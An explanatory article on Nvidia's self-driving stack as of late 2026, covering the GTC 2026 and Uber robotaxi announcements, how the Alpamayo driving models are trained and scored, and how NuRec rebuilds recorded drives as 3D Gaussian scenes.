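# Nvidia's four-layer computing stack for self-driving cars and its NuRec simulator

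## What Nvidia described at GTC 2026 and what the four layers are

Nvidia is an American company that designs graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI models. According to 42how's *Is Nvidia Ready to Dominate Autonomous Driving?*, it began investing in its car business in 2015 and now has nearly four thousand people working there. The business makes the computer in a self-driving car and much of the software that runs on it. It also supplies the data-centre machines and simulators that developers use to train and test that software. The most demanding use for these products is the robotaxi, a ride-hailing car that drives itself, with no human driver responsible for it. A robotaxi relies on a driving model, a trained network that turns sensor data into a planned path.

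SAE, an association of engineers, grades driving automation in levels. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road constantly. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car asks. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within its operational design domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and times in which it is meant to work. Passengers can learn little from the term "Level 4" without knowing the domain. For example, one company's domain might be the centre of San Francisco at up to 40 miles an hour, day and night, but never in snow.

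### The announcements of 16 March 2026

GTC is Nvidia's yearly developer conference in San Jose. Jensen Huang, the chief executive, turned to cars two hours and five minutes into a keynote that lasted two hours and nineteen minutes. TechInsights' *Unpacking the NVIDIA GTC 2026 Keynote for Automotive* (2026) fairly describes the speech as not an automotive event in any conventional sense. Huang said that "the ChatGPT moment of self-driving cars has arrived" and that four more carmakers, BYD, Hyundai, Nissan and Geely, had joined Nvidia's "robotaxi ready" platform (Nvidia, 2026). The platform is DRIVE Hyperion, a reference design for the computers and sensors of a self-driving car.

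Huang added that the four carmakers build 18 million cars a year. That figure is their total production, and nobody has said how many of those cars will carry Hyperion.

Nvidia's press release of the same day (Nvidia, 2026) lists BYD, Geely, Isuzu and Nissan, whereas Huang's speech named Hyundai instead of Isuzu. Isuzu is developing a self-driving bus with the Japanese software company TIER IV. Nissan's cars will use driving software from Wayve, a British developer. A carmaker can therefore adopt Hyperion without using Nvidia's own driving software. The release uses "Level 4-ready" to describe a vehicle with enough computing and sensing to run a Level 4 system. Whether the car then reaches Level 4 depends on the software and on evidence that the software is good enough.

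### The plan with Uber

In October 2025, Nvidia and Uber agreed to work on a network of 100,000 vehicles. Uber would run the ride-hailing side, and Gizmodo reported that the cars would come from partners such as Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Lucid. In March 2026, Nvidia also promised to supply the driving software. Uber and Nvidia's *NVIDIA to Launch L4 Software-Driven Robotaxis on Uber Across 28 Cities* (2026) describes a fleet that runs entirely on Nvidia software. The fleet is due to start in Los Angeles and San Francisco in the first half of 2027 and to reach 28 cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia by 2028.

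Each city is to go through three phases. In the first, cars collect data that Nvidia uses to train its Alpamayo driving model on local traffic habits. The second is an "operator-led launch", presumably with a person in the car who can take over. In the third, the fleet goes driverless. The order makes sense because each new city extends the operational design domain, and the model has to learn it.

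It is also unclear what will start in early 2027. The companies use "launch" for the operator-led phase, so they could meet the date with a human still on board. The 2028 target of 28 cities "with driverless operations" is stricter. Neither release specifies the streets, speeds or weather in which the cars will operate. Nvidia's release ends with the usual legal notice that its forward-looking statements are not guarantees and that it will offer many of the products "when-and-if-available".

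Xinzhou Wu, who heads Nvidia's automotive business, told 42how that Nvidia supplies driving software and a platform other developers can build on, while Uber continues to deal with riders. Nvidia does not intend to run taxis itself. Wu expected the provider, not the person in the seat, to be responsible for crashes at Levels 3 and 4, but said that Nvidia, the carmakers and operators such as Uber were still discussing how to divide that responsibility.

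By early December 2026 the start date was still ahead, and the autumn's news about driverless cars on Uber concerned other companies' software:

- On 24 November Uber, the carmaker Lucid and the self-driving developer Nuro began tests with nobody at the wheel, as Moon (2026), in *Uber and Lucid start testing fully driverless rides for their robotaxis*, reported. Focal News' *Uber Launches Driverless Robotaxi Testing in Bay Area* (2026) places them in Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale. Nuro's system does the driving, on an Nvidia computer.
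- On 2 December Motional, which belongs mostly to Hyundai, began to carry Uber customers in Las Vegas in fully driverless cars, according to Broderick (2026), in *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*.

AiSeek's *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026) reports that the cars in the Lucid programme drove with safety operators for almost a year before going driverless, and that the public launch has slipped from 2026 to the first quarter of 2027. If Nvidia's software needs a similar period, and the operator-led phase opens in the first half of 2027, Los Angeles and San Francisco would go driverless in the first half of 2028. The other 26 cities would have to go through the same phases almost in parallel, which is possible but leaves little time for a city that turns out to be difficult.

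Uber's own figures are hard to reconcile with the plan. TechSpot's *Uber is spending $10 billion to deploy 120,000 robotaxis across 15 cities* (2026) reports that the company pledged that money and that number of cars in August. ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026) reports that when Uber announced its results in November, it spoke of more than 2,000 autonomous cars by 2027, which is the better guide to the near term.

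Nvidia repeated the 28-city target in September, in looser terms. *Physical AI Takes the Wheel* says Uber "is scaling its fleet of NVIDIA DRIVE Hyperion", which describes hardware and would be true whoever supplied the cars' software. The most likely vehicle for the all-Nvidia fleet is the Mercedes S-Class, since the same text describes an S-Class robotaxi with Uber as a partner and Nvidia's own Level 4 software. Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October. Zurvas (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines*, quotes their aim as "safe highly automated driving in the next decade", which is much less definite than the first half of 2027.

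### Three computers, five layers, or four

Nvidia itself counts three computers, which Huang listed in the keynote as one for training, one for synthetic data and simulation, and one inside the robot, which here means the car. In an interview with the All-In podcast that week, Huang said the second computer was for evaluation. The September text also lists three computers and calls the second the "simulation and validation computer". Wu spoke of a "three-computer problem" in The Verge's *Even Nvidia's head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026).

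Wu also divides the same products into a "five-layer cake", which 42how lists from the bottom up: the Hyperion hardware; Halos OS, an operating system with safety functions; the Alpamayo model; DRIVE AV, the software that turns a model's abilities into actual driving; and, together at the top, the training and simulation tools. Huang described a different set of five layers at GTC, covering the AI industry as a whole. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) lists them as power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications.

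Neither count is ideal for following data through the system. Most of the detail in Wu's cake is about the car, and everything that happens in the data centre is in one or two layers. The three computers are closer, but the second one both builds artificial scenes and judges how a driving model behaves in them, and either job can fail separately. A score can be wrong because the scene was badly built or because the scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour. Nvidia makes a similar distinction in its safety report between simulation that adds to the training data during development and simulation used for evaluation.

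Splitting the second computer's work in this way gives four layers. The division is by function, and Huang did not make it. (An older document, Nvidia's *Self-Driving Safety Report*, does have "four pillars", but one of them is a safety and cybersecurity programme, so they are a different four.)

| Layer | Task | Hardware | Main software | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Fit the driving model to examples | DGX data-centre systems | Alpamayo models, datasets and training recipes | Recorded and synthetic drives | A trained driving model |
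| Scene building | Rebuild recorded drives in 3D and vary them | RTX PRO servers | Omniverse NuRec, Cosmos | Camera and lidar recordings | Scenes a simulator can show from new positions |
| Evaluation | Let the model drive in the scenes and score it | RTX PRO servers | AlpaSim | The trained model and the scenes | Scores and a record of failures |
| In the car | Drive | DRIVE Hyperion, with two DRIVE AGX Thor chips | Halos OS, DRIVE AV | Live sensor data | Steering, braking and acceleration, plus new recordings |

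The two middle rows share their hardware, which is presumably why Nvidia counts them as one computer. Counterpoint Research's *In Physical AI Era, NVIDIA Redefines Autonomous Driving* (2026), which draws on an interview with Wu, describes the computers as a closed loop because the last row's output is also the first row's input. Cars collect data, the data centre trains a model on it, the simulator checks the model, and the new model goes back to the cars.

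### One double-parked van, four layers

Suppose a car collecting data comes up behind a delivery van double-parked on a two-lane street. The driver waits for a gap, crosses the centre line and passes. Cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) record the scene, and the car logs its own motion. Engineers call this car the ego vehicle, to distinguish it from the traffic around it. In the first layer, the driving model trains on this clip and many thousands of others, and learns to plan a path like the one the human took. A developer can check this with an open-loop test, which compares the model's planned path with the recorded one but never carries out the plan. If the model plans to pass half a metre too close to the van, the test can't show the consequences, because the next recorded frame still shows the street from where the human drove. In the second layer, NuRec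 turns the clip into a 3D scene that a simulator can show from positions the recording car never occupied, and Cosmos, a network that generates video, produces the same street in rain or at dusk. In the third layer, the model controls the ego vehicle in a closed-loop simulation, where its actions move the car and so change its next camera and lidar readings. Passing half a metre too close may now scrape a mirror, which the scoring tools record. A version that does well enough goes into the fourth layer, the car, where it drives in live traffic and a mistake can't be rerun.

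In a video shown during the keynote, a Mercedes running Alpamayo explains its driving aloud, saying, "There's a double parked vehicle in my lane. I'm going around it." This is weak evidence, since Nvidia chose the clip and double parking is common in large cities. A reporter's account of a ride through San Francisco, in techyes' *Nvidia autonomous vehicle xinzhou wu interview* (2026), mentions double-parked cars along with traffic signals and four-way stops, and found that the system handled all of them.

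Cases get harder when something else happens at the same moment, such as the van's door opening while a cyclist squeezes through on the left and a bus comes the other way. Each such combination is rare, but there are so many of them that a large fleet will keep meeting one or another. This is known as the long tail. Later in the same keynote video, after moving on from cars to robots in general, the narrator says, "Real world data will never be enough to train for every scenario". This is a reasonable argument for the two middle layers, although Nvidia sells them and so has an interest in making it.

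### Does every robotaxi company run on Nvidia?

In *Physical AI Takes the Wheel*, Nvidia states that every major robotaxi programme operating at commercial scale runs on its "modular stack", which spans training, simulation and in-vehicle computing, "or a combination of the three". This wording includes a company that trains on Nvidia's GPUs and does everything else itself. The customer list that follows gives one use for Tesla, which is training its networks on Nvidia supercomputers. Tesla designs its own chips for the car. Nvidia lists only the in-car computer for Waabi, and for the ride-hailing company Bolt it lists "NVIDIA technologies" without saying which. Zoox uses Nvidia for training, simulation and in-vehicle computing.

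The list omits Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, and the Chinese firm Baidu. Both run large commercial services and should be included among the major programmes. Counterpoint Research places Waymo in Nvidia's "ecosystem" but does not name a product that Waymo uses. Nvidia's claim may still be true, because few developers train large networks without its GPUs. But Nvidia has not shown that it holds for these two programmes, which are among the most important, and it does not define "major" or "commercial scale". Nvidia has made similar claims for years. Its older post *Shifting Paradigms, Not Gears* uses the phrase "virtually every robotaxi maker and supplier".

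Nvidia has a commercial reason to count this way. Wu told The Verge that Nvidia hopes for a percentage of the revenue from every mile that cars drive autonomously, so it gains from any customer, whichever layer the customer buys. Huang described this to Stratechery as openness, saying customers can take "whatever piece they would like" and need not use only Nvidia's chips or software. Because customers can buy any layer, the length of the customer list is not evidence of how well Nvidia's own software drives. The September list mentions that software at Level 4 for only one robotaxi, the Mercedes S-Class, which its makers are still developing.

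## How the driving model is trained

Nvidia's own product for the training layer is Alpamayo, a family of driving models whose weights anyone can download. They are vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and output written reasoning and a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (Wang, Luo et al., 2025) describes how the first model works, and Nvidia introduced that model as Alpamayo 1 at the CES trade show in January 2026. Three more versions followed within the year.

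| Version | Date | Parameters | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 | January 2026 | 10 billion | Written reasoning ahead of the path |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | March 2026 | 10 billion | Route instructions in plain language, a variable number of cameras |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Summer 2026 | 34 billion | A view all round the car, automatic labelling of other recordings |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge | November 2026 | 2 billion | Small enough for the car, reasons only when needed |

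Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of a network's size. Nvidia's *LLM Info* lists the two 10-billion-parameter models under the newer names "1 Nano" and "1.5 Nano".

### From camera video to a path

An Alpamayo model takes as input a short video and a record of the car's recent motion. Wang and colleagues' experiments used two seconds of history from two forward cameras, one wide-angle and one telephoto. Nvidia's released version uses four cameras, according to *Training Cars to Reason*. Developers can add a route instruction such as "turn left in 200m". An encoder cuts each image into patches and turns them into tokens, the units a language model works with. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens.

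The record of past motion is useful, but it can also mislead the network. A car that was braking half a second ago is usually still braking, so a network can do well on recorded drives by continuing whatever the car was doing, while making little use of information about the road. Engineers call this the copycat problem. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), which presents a small open driving model from outside Nvidia, treats it as one of two key difficulties in training.

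The tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a vision-language model that Nvidia had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about the physical world. It generates its reasoning one token at a time. When the car is behind the double-parked van from the previous section, a good output would be something like "nudge left around the stopped van, since the oncoming lane is clear". A smaller network, the action expert, then produces the path. According to Nvidia, Cosmos-Reason accounts for 8.2 billion parameters in the 10-billion-parameter model and the action expert for 2.3 billion.

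For each of 64 steps of a tenth of a second, the action expert outputs an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns), which a simple equation of motion converts into positions. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres a second that brakes at 2 metres per second squared slows to 9.8 metres a second in one step and covers 0.99 metres. Wang and colleagues first tried training on positions, but sensor noise often interfered.

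The action expert produces these numbers with a method called flow matching. The training program mixes a recorded sequence of controls, *a*, with random noise, *ε*, to get *ta* + (1 − *t*)*ε*, where *t* is between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict *a* − *ε*, the direction from the noise to the recorded controls, from this mixture. When the model plans a drive, it starts from pure noise and takes five or ten steps in the predicted direction. Different noise leads to different paths, so the model can produce several candidates for the same scene.

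A flow-matching decoder raised the share of plans with comfortable acceleration from 44% to 97%, compared with a model that wrote out its path as tokens. In AlpaSim, Nvidia's closed-loop simulator, it also raised the average distance between incidents that were the ego vehicle's fault from 0.59 to 1.27 kilometres.

### Where the reasoning labels come from

A recorded drive shows what the driver did but not why. Earlier datasets added free-form comments to explain the driver's actions, but many were no help in learning to drive. Some only advised caution, and others mentioned causes that the labeller knew from watching the rest of the clip but the driver could not yet have seen. *Alpamayo-R1* uses labels that Nvidia calls Chain of Causation. Each explanation is tied to one decision and can include only causes that were visible before it.

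Rules first select clips in which the driver clearly made a decision. For the double-parked van, they mark a keyframe half a second before the car moves off the centre of its lane. The labeller watches the two seconds before the keyframe and notes what could have mattered, such as the van and whether the oncoming lane was clear. After noting these, the labeller watches the next six seconds and chooses from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering. The choice for the van would be an "out-of-lane nudge", a brief crossing of the lane line to get round a blockage. If the driver had to wait for a gap, a separate category called "nudge preparation" covers the wait. Finally, the labeller writes a sentence or two connecting the decision to the causes already noted.

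The dataset has 700,000 clips, too many to label by hand. Wang and colleagues want human-verified labels for about a tenth of the data, with a second annotator checking each label and auditors rechecking 10 to 20% of them. Large vision-language models such as GPT-5 label the rest of the dataset, using the video and the car's recorded motion.

GPT-5 also graded a sample of 2,000 labels and scored the structured ones 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form text. Using the same model to help write the labels and then grade them is somewhat circular, although its grades matched those of human graders 92% of the time. Better grading still can't confirm the drivers' actual reasons, because nobody asked them. Each label is a plausible reconstruction, and a driver may have slowed for a cyclist the labeller didn't notice.

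Nvidia now offers Alpamayo 2 Super for the same job. Nvidia compared the model's labels with experts' labels on 8,000 clips and reports a similarity score of 0.652, against 0.450 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general vision-language model. Nvidia reports the same two scores for a separate question-answering test, so one pair may be a copying error. The model normally sees the path the car went on to take. When a recording doesn't include that path, Nvidia's example code has the model predict one and then explain it as though someone had driven it, which seems a riskier source of training data.

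### Imitation first, then rewards

Training begins with imitation. Engineers write each recorded path as 128 tokens, two for each of the 64 steps, and train the backbone to predict them from the video and past motion. They then train it on the labelled clips to reproduce the written reasoning, followed by the path. Wang and colleagues argue that imitation isn't enough, partly because the model can mention objects that aren't in the scene and nothing forces the text and the path to agree. In one example, the model correctly writes that the car should stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but on the planned path the car stops halfway and never moves again.

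Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model makes several attempts at the same scene and training favours the better ones. The method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each attempt with the average of its group. If four attempts earn rewards of 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2, so the last attempt becomes more likely and the first less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from what it learned by imitation. The reward has these parts:

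- **Reasoning:** another large model, such as DeepSeek-R1, compares the text with the label and marks it from 0 to 5.
- **Agreement:** a program translates the path into simple manoeuvres such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and checks them against the behaviour described in the text. The attempt gets 1 if both speed and steering match, and otherwise 0.
- **Path quality:** the reward favours paths close to the human driver's and penalises collisions and jerky motion.

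Because this takes a lot of compute, the training set focuses on scenes where the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs conflict most with the rewards, and adds a similar number of random scenes.

All of this is still open-loop, so the model can learn that a plan would hit the van, but it gets no practice at recovering after drifting 30 centimetres to one side. Nvidia added that practice with AlpaGym, announced in *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. AlpaGym applies the same reinforcement learning method while the model drives in AlpaSim, and includes simulated traffic that responds to the ego vehicle.

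According to Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), this improved Alpamayo 2 Edge's closed-loop driving by 48.9% over the best version without it. If the test also ran in AlpaSim, which seems likely, some of this large gain may come from behavior that works better in the simulator than on the road.

### How far the planned path is from the recorded one

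The usual open-loop score is minimum average displacement error, or minADE. For one planned path, the average displacement error is the distance between the planned and the recorded position, averaged over all time steps. The model then gets several tries, and only the best counts:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k=1,\dots,K}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left\lVert \hat{p}^{(k)}_t-p_t\right\rVert$$

Here *K* is the number of candidate paths, *T* the number of time steps, *p* the recorded position and *p̂* the position in the candidate. Suppose the human driver passed the van, and the model produces two candidates that we check at three time steps. The first also passes the van and is off by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 metres, an average of 0.4. The second waits behind the van and is off by 1, 4 and 7 metres, an average of 4. The minADE is the smaller average, 0.4 metres.

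The model gets that score even if the car would have waited. The 4 metres also do not show that waiting was wrong, since it may have been safer. Allowing six tries greatly reduces the measured error. For models with half a billion parameters, *Alpamayo-R1* reports errors of just under a metre for the best of six paths, but 2.12 metres for the single most likely path after imitation training.

Wang and colleagues tested what reasoning adds by training otherwise similar models on paths alone, paths with manoeuvre names, and paths with full reasoning. The table gives the best-of-six error over six seconds, in metres.

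| Test clips | Model size | Path only | With manoeuvres | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no route given | 0.5 billion | 0.971 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| Ordinary, no route given | 3 billion | 0.976 | 0.927 | 0.908 |
| Ordinary, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.834 | 0.821 | 0.794 |
| Challenging, route given | 0.5 billion | 0.994 | 0.928 | 0.868 |

The paper's headline improvement of 12% comes from the last row. Reasoning helps in every row, and most on the challenging clips, which fits Nvidia's case for using it in rare driving situations. But about half of the gain in the last row comes from naming the manoeuvres, before the model gives any causes. The models in the table are also much smaller than the 10-billion-parameter one that Nvidia released.

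The closed-loop evidence is thinner, coming from 75 difficult 20-second scenes. The ego vehicle left the road in 11% of them with reasoning and 17% without, a useful improvement. Close encounters with other road users fell from 4% to 3%, which the paper reports as a 25% reduction. That is a difference of about one scene, and the margins of error are two and three percentage points. The distance driven between at-fault incidents hardly changed, at 0.87 kilometres with reasoning and 0.86 without. In the abstract of the January 2026 revision, Wang and colleagues replace the off-road and close-encounter figures with a 35% reduction in close encounters and don't explain the change.

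*Physical AI Takes the Wheel* reports that minADE fell much further, by 43% from 2.08 to 1.18, after Nvidia added manoeuvres and reasoning to the training data. It describes the test only as "a challenging autonomous driving evaluation" and doesn't name the dataset, the model or the number of candidate paths. The figures match none of the results in *Alpamayo-R1*. Both are also worse than the 0.916 metres that Nvidia reports for Alpamayo 1.5 on 1,434 challenging clips from its open dataset, so the model was probably smaller, the clips harder or the candidate paths fewer. One guess is that the model produced a single path per clip, because 2.08 is close to the 2.12 metres mentioned above. Without the test details, the 43% can't be compared with other results, so the 12% is the better figure to use.

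### From a large model to one that fits in a car

Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, which makes it too big to drive a car, and Nvidia intends it mainly as a teacher for smaller models. In distillation, a small model trains on what a large one produces. Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) mentions two methods. With output supervision, the small model learns to reproduce the large model's paths and reasoning. With feature supervision, it also learns to match some of the large model's internal signals, which carry more information than the output alone. The large model can run slowly in a data centre because only the small one has to react to traffic in real time.

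Alpamayo 2 Super has over three times as many parameters as Alpamayo 1.5, but Nvidia's own comparison shows little difference in driving. Its best-of-six error is 0.911 metres, half a centimetre better. In AlpaSim it scored 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes, against 1.37 ± 0.10, so the ranges overlap. Its lead is clearer on questions about driving scenes, where it scored 79.2 against 74.2 on the LingoQA benchmark. On Nvidia's test of driving reasoning, however, it scored 0.433, below the general-purpose GPT-5.5 at 0.502. Its advantage as a teacher probably comes more from its all-round view and the labels it can write than from its paths.

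Alpamayo 2 Edge is the 2-billion-parameter version that Nvidia made to run in the car. Nvidia built it on a small reasoning model, Cosmos 3 Edge, and then trained it with closed-loop reinforcement learning. It is unclear how much of its skill comes from Alpamayo 2 Super. To keep the reasoning from getting worse as the model shrank, Nvidia used a separate model, AlpaJudge, whose scores it had calibrated against human judgements. AlpaJudge scores reasoning, helps select useful training examples and supplies rewards. The Edge model skips reasoning in routine driving, which saves time on the car's computer.

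### What the model has seen

Wang and colleagues used 80,000 hours of driving from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries. Nvidia has not released most of this data. KE:SAI objects that Alpamayo 1 was released without the data or the training recipe, and thinks Nvidia probably selected the 80,000 hours from more than a million. Nvidia has since published scripts for the later training stages and manually verified reasoning labels for part of its open dataset.

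Nvidia says the open dataset holds 1,727 hours from 25 countries and over 2,500 cities. It has about 2% as many hours as the private collection but covers more cities, so either Nvidia counts cities differently for the two datasets or the open one includes data that the private one doesn't. The open dataset averages about 41 minutes per city, which is good for learning how roads vary around the world but far too little for learning how people drive in Los Angeles. Even the private collection averages only about 47 hours per city.

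Uber's contribution should help with this. In the first phase of the 28-city plan, cars collect local data, and Nvidia describes a joint "data factory" that will search the fleet's recordings for rare scenarios. Nvidia does not say how many hours of data Uber has supplied or will supply.

There is some evidence that searching for useful clips matters more than adding more clips. When Wang and colleagues trained their half-billion-parameter model, its error was 0.880 metres with 500,000 clips and 0.874 metres with 2 million, an improvement of less than 1% for four times the data. They kept the amount of training fixed, and a larger model might have made better use of the extra clips. Still, another million clips of cars following other cars are unlikely to teach the model much about a van door opening into its path.

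The simplest way to find rare events is to write rules. The rules in *Alpamayo-R1* use signs such as sudden braking or a move off the lane centre. One category, "risky driving", includes parked cars that back out and oncoming cars that cross into the lane. Newer tools use a model for part of the search. Alpamayo 2 Super can tag clips by manoeuvre or answer questions about them, so an engineer could search for cyclists squeezing past a stopped van. The Decoder's *Nvidia wants to swap robotics' data problem for a compute problem* describes a pipeline in which one Cosmos tool selects recordings, another generates variations and a third checks the quality.

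Both approaches can miss the unusual scenes the search is meant to find. A rule finds only what its writer thought of, and a model is least reliable on the scenes least like its training data. The Decoder's headline slightly overstates how far computing can replace real driving data, since Nvidia still needs recordings from Uber's fleet.

### Does the written reasoning cause the path?

The Next Web's *Nvidia opens up Alpamayo 2, a driving model that reasons out loud* calls the model a pitch for "a more interpretable kind of autonomy". Nvidia wants engineers to use the model's written reasoning to work out whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or action. This works only if the written reasoning influences the path the model chooses. Otherwise, an engineer who reads "slowing for the cyclist" after a crash could investigate the wrong problem.

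The design does not guarantee that the written reasoning influences the path. The action expert has access to the reasoning and to the internal representation of the video and past motion, so it could use the text or work from the images instead. If the text and the path both depend on the same images, they will usually agree even when neither influences the other.

Wang and colleagues measure how often the reasoning text and the path agree, using the same rule-based check that supplies the reward. After imitation training, the agreement score was 0.62. When they rewarded only the quality of the reasoning, its marks rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but agreement fell to 0.53 and the error of the most likely path grew from 2.12 to 2.19 metres. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the text controls the path. Adding the reward for agreement raised the agreement score to 0.85 and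 reduced the error to 1.92 metres. In about one case in seven, the text and the path still conflict or the program can't interpret the text. The higher score is also less impressive because the model was trained to increase it.

Models trained with reasoning labels get better results, which is evidence that the labels help. But the labels could help only during training, by teaching the backbone to notice stopped vans and oncoming traffic, even if the action expert never uses the written reasoning. KE:SAI's model provides some indirect outside evidence. It has 68 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Alpamayo 1's, and trains in under a day on eight GPUs, but it outperformed Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in AlpaSim. A network that small presumably writes no reasoning, so a model can do well in Nvidia's simulator without it. Alpamayo may still rely on its own reasoning, and reasoning may help in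 situations too rare for the benchmark to cover.

A direct test of whether the path depends on the reasoning would keep the video fixed and change the reasoning text. If someone replaced "nudge left around the van" with "stop behind the van" before the action expert started, a path that depended on the reasoning would end behind the van. Alpamayo 1.5 follows typed route instructions, so words can affect its path, but those instructions come from outside the model, and it is trained to obey them. The main experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* don't include this test, but the weights are public, so researchers outside Nvidia can run it.

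## How NuRec turns a recorded drive into a 3D scene

Omniverse NuRec uses camera and lidar recordings to build the scenes in which closed-loop training and testing take place. Its technique, neural reconstruction, fits a 3D scene to the recorded sensor data by optimisation. A program starts with a rough scene, renders it from the recording car's position, compares the result with the real image and adjusts the scene to reduce the difference. After many thousands of rounds, it can also render the street from positions the car never occupied.

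### From NeRF to open-source NuRec

Older driving simulators show streets that artists modelled by hand. Nick Schneider, who manages neural reconstruction at Nvidia, used to validate software for self-driving trucks. In *Interview with Nick Schneider, Neural Reconstruction Manager at NVIDIA*, he told Rubloff that this software behaved differently in conventional simulators than on the road.

In 2020, researchers introduced neural radiance fields, or NeRFs. A NeRF is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. Rendering is slow because a program must query the network at many points along the line of sight for each pixel. In 2022, Nvidia previewed the Neural Reconstruction Engine for its DRIVE Sim simulator. According to Cragun's *Reconstructing the Real World in DRIVE Sim With AI*, the engine would extract the street, reusable 3D objects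 and the behaviour of road users from recorded video. NuRec now extracts the street and the objects, and the simulator that uses its scenes handles most of the road users' behaviour.

*3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues, 2023) eased the speed problem by representing scenes as many soft, coloured, semi-transparent ellipsoids. The method rendered complete scenes at 1080p and at least 30 frames a second. Nvidia's researchers then adapted it to car cameras, first with ray tracing, which Schneider described as too slow for direct use, and then with a faster method called 3DGUT.

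Nvidia announced NuRec at the SIGGRAPH graphics conference in 2025 and made it generally available at GTC 2026. *NVIDIA Omniverse NuRec Reaches General Availability* reports that Nvidia considers it ready for enterprise use. The package included a software container for reconstruction and rendering, libraries that build on the open-source gsplat renderer, and a data format called NCore. With version 26.10 in October 2026, Nvidia published NuRec's source code under the Apache 2.0 licence (Nvidia, *Release Notes*, 2026). A month later, according to Rubloff, the open-source driving simulator CARLA added support for an older version, 26.04.

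Nvidia warns that NuRec 26.08 does not exactly reproduce scenes built with 26.06, and that 26.09 does not exactly reproduce those built with 26.08. It advises developers who need an old result to keep the old container. Anyone comparing two driving models should run both in the same scene files, because otherwise part of the difference in their results could come from the reconstruction.

### Converting the recording to NCore

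The first step is to convert the recording to NCore, which gives data from different cars the same structure. Nvidia splits each recording into components for camera images, lidar measurements, poses (positions and orientations), calibration and labels. Calibration covers how each lens bends light (the intrinsics) and each sensor's position and angle on the car (the extrinsics). NCore stores nothing that a program could work out from the other data, so an engineer can correct a calibration without rewriting the images.

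The sensors do not all record at once. In one Nvidia example, ten cameras run independently of each other. NCore therefore keeps a start and end time for every camera frame and a timestamp for every lidar ray, and it timestamps the car's poses to the microsecond.

Small errors in calibration or timing can distort the scene. If the calibration has a camera turned by half a degree, an object 30 metres away appears 26 centimetres from where it should be. If a camera's clock is 20 milliseconds off and the car is travelling at 15 metres a second, the program places the camera 30 centimetres from its true position. The optimiser cannot detect which sensor is wrong, so it produces a compromise that fits all of them badly. A lamp post may come out blurred or doubled, or it may be at the wrong distance but still look right from the recorded path.

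NuRec can correct small errors in the recorded positions and angles of the car and its cameras while it fits the scene. Since September 2026, Nvidia has offered a mode that adjusts the car's recorded path by up to 25 centimetres and 3 degrees, and each camera's recorded mounting by up to 10 centimetres and 3 degrees. A clip with larger errors needs a new calibration first.

### Masks and labels

A second container then runs ready-made networks over the recording to produce what Nvidia calls auxiliary data. Nvidia's *Generate NuRec Auxiliary Data* lists several kinds:

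- **Segmentation masks** give every pixel a class, such as road, vehicle or sky.
- **Lidar labels** carry those classes over to the lidar points, along with a record of which cameras could see each point. They depend on the segmentation masks.
- **An ego mask** marks the part of each image that shows the recording car itself. Without it, the optimiser would try to build a bonnet into the street at every position along the drive.
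- **Depth estimates** give a distance for each pixel. They are optional, and off by default.

Mistakes in these labels carry over into the scene. For example, if the segmentation network labels a white van as sky, the optimiser may paint the van onto the distant background.

NuRec also needs tracks for the other road users. A track is a series of 3D boxes that follows one object through the clip, with a class and an identification number. The tracks come with the NCore data, as labels made by people or an automatic labeller. They determine which objects can move in the finished scene.

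### What a Gaussian stores

NuRec builds the scene from 3D Gaussians. Each is a soft ellipsoid, densest at its centre and fading smoothly outwards. At a point *x*, its density relative to the centre is

$$G(x)=\exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

where *μ* is the centre and *Σ*, the covariance matrix, sets the ellipsoid's size, shape and direction. A program could adjust the entries of *Σ* directly, but a small step might then produce a matrix that describes no ellipsoid at all, with a negative squared width in some direction. Gaussian splatting avoids this by building the covariance from a rotation *R* and a scaling *S*:

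$$\Sigma = R\,S\,S^{T}R^{T}$$

For a patch of road, the optimiser might arrive at scales of 30, 30 and 1 centimetres, which describe a flat disc. The rotation tilts the disc to match the slope of the street. Any values the optimiser tries for *R* and *S* produce a valid shape.

| Property | Numbers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | Where the centre is |
| Scale | 3 | How far it extends along each of its own axes |
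| Rotation | 4 | Which way those axes point |
| Opacity | 1 | How much light it blocks at its centre |
| Colour | 48 | Its red, green and blue from every direction |

Colour takes up so many numbers because surfaces look different from different angles. Wet asphalt, for example, shines when a driver looks towards the sun but appears dark when the driver faces away from it. Each of the three colour channels has 16 coefficients, which weight smooth patterns on a sphere called spherical harmonics. The renderer calculates the colour by adding up the values of the weighted patterns for the viewing direction.

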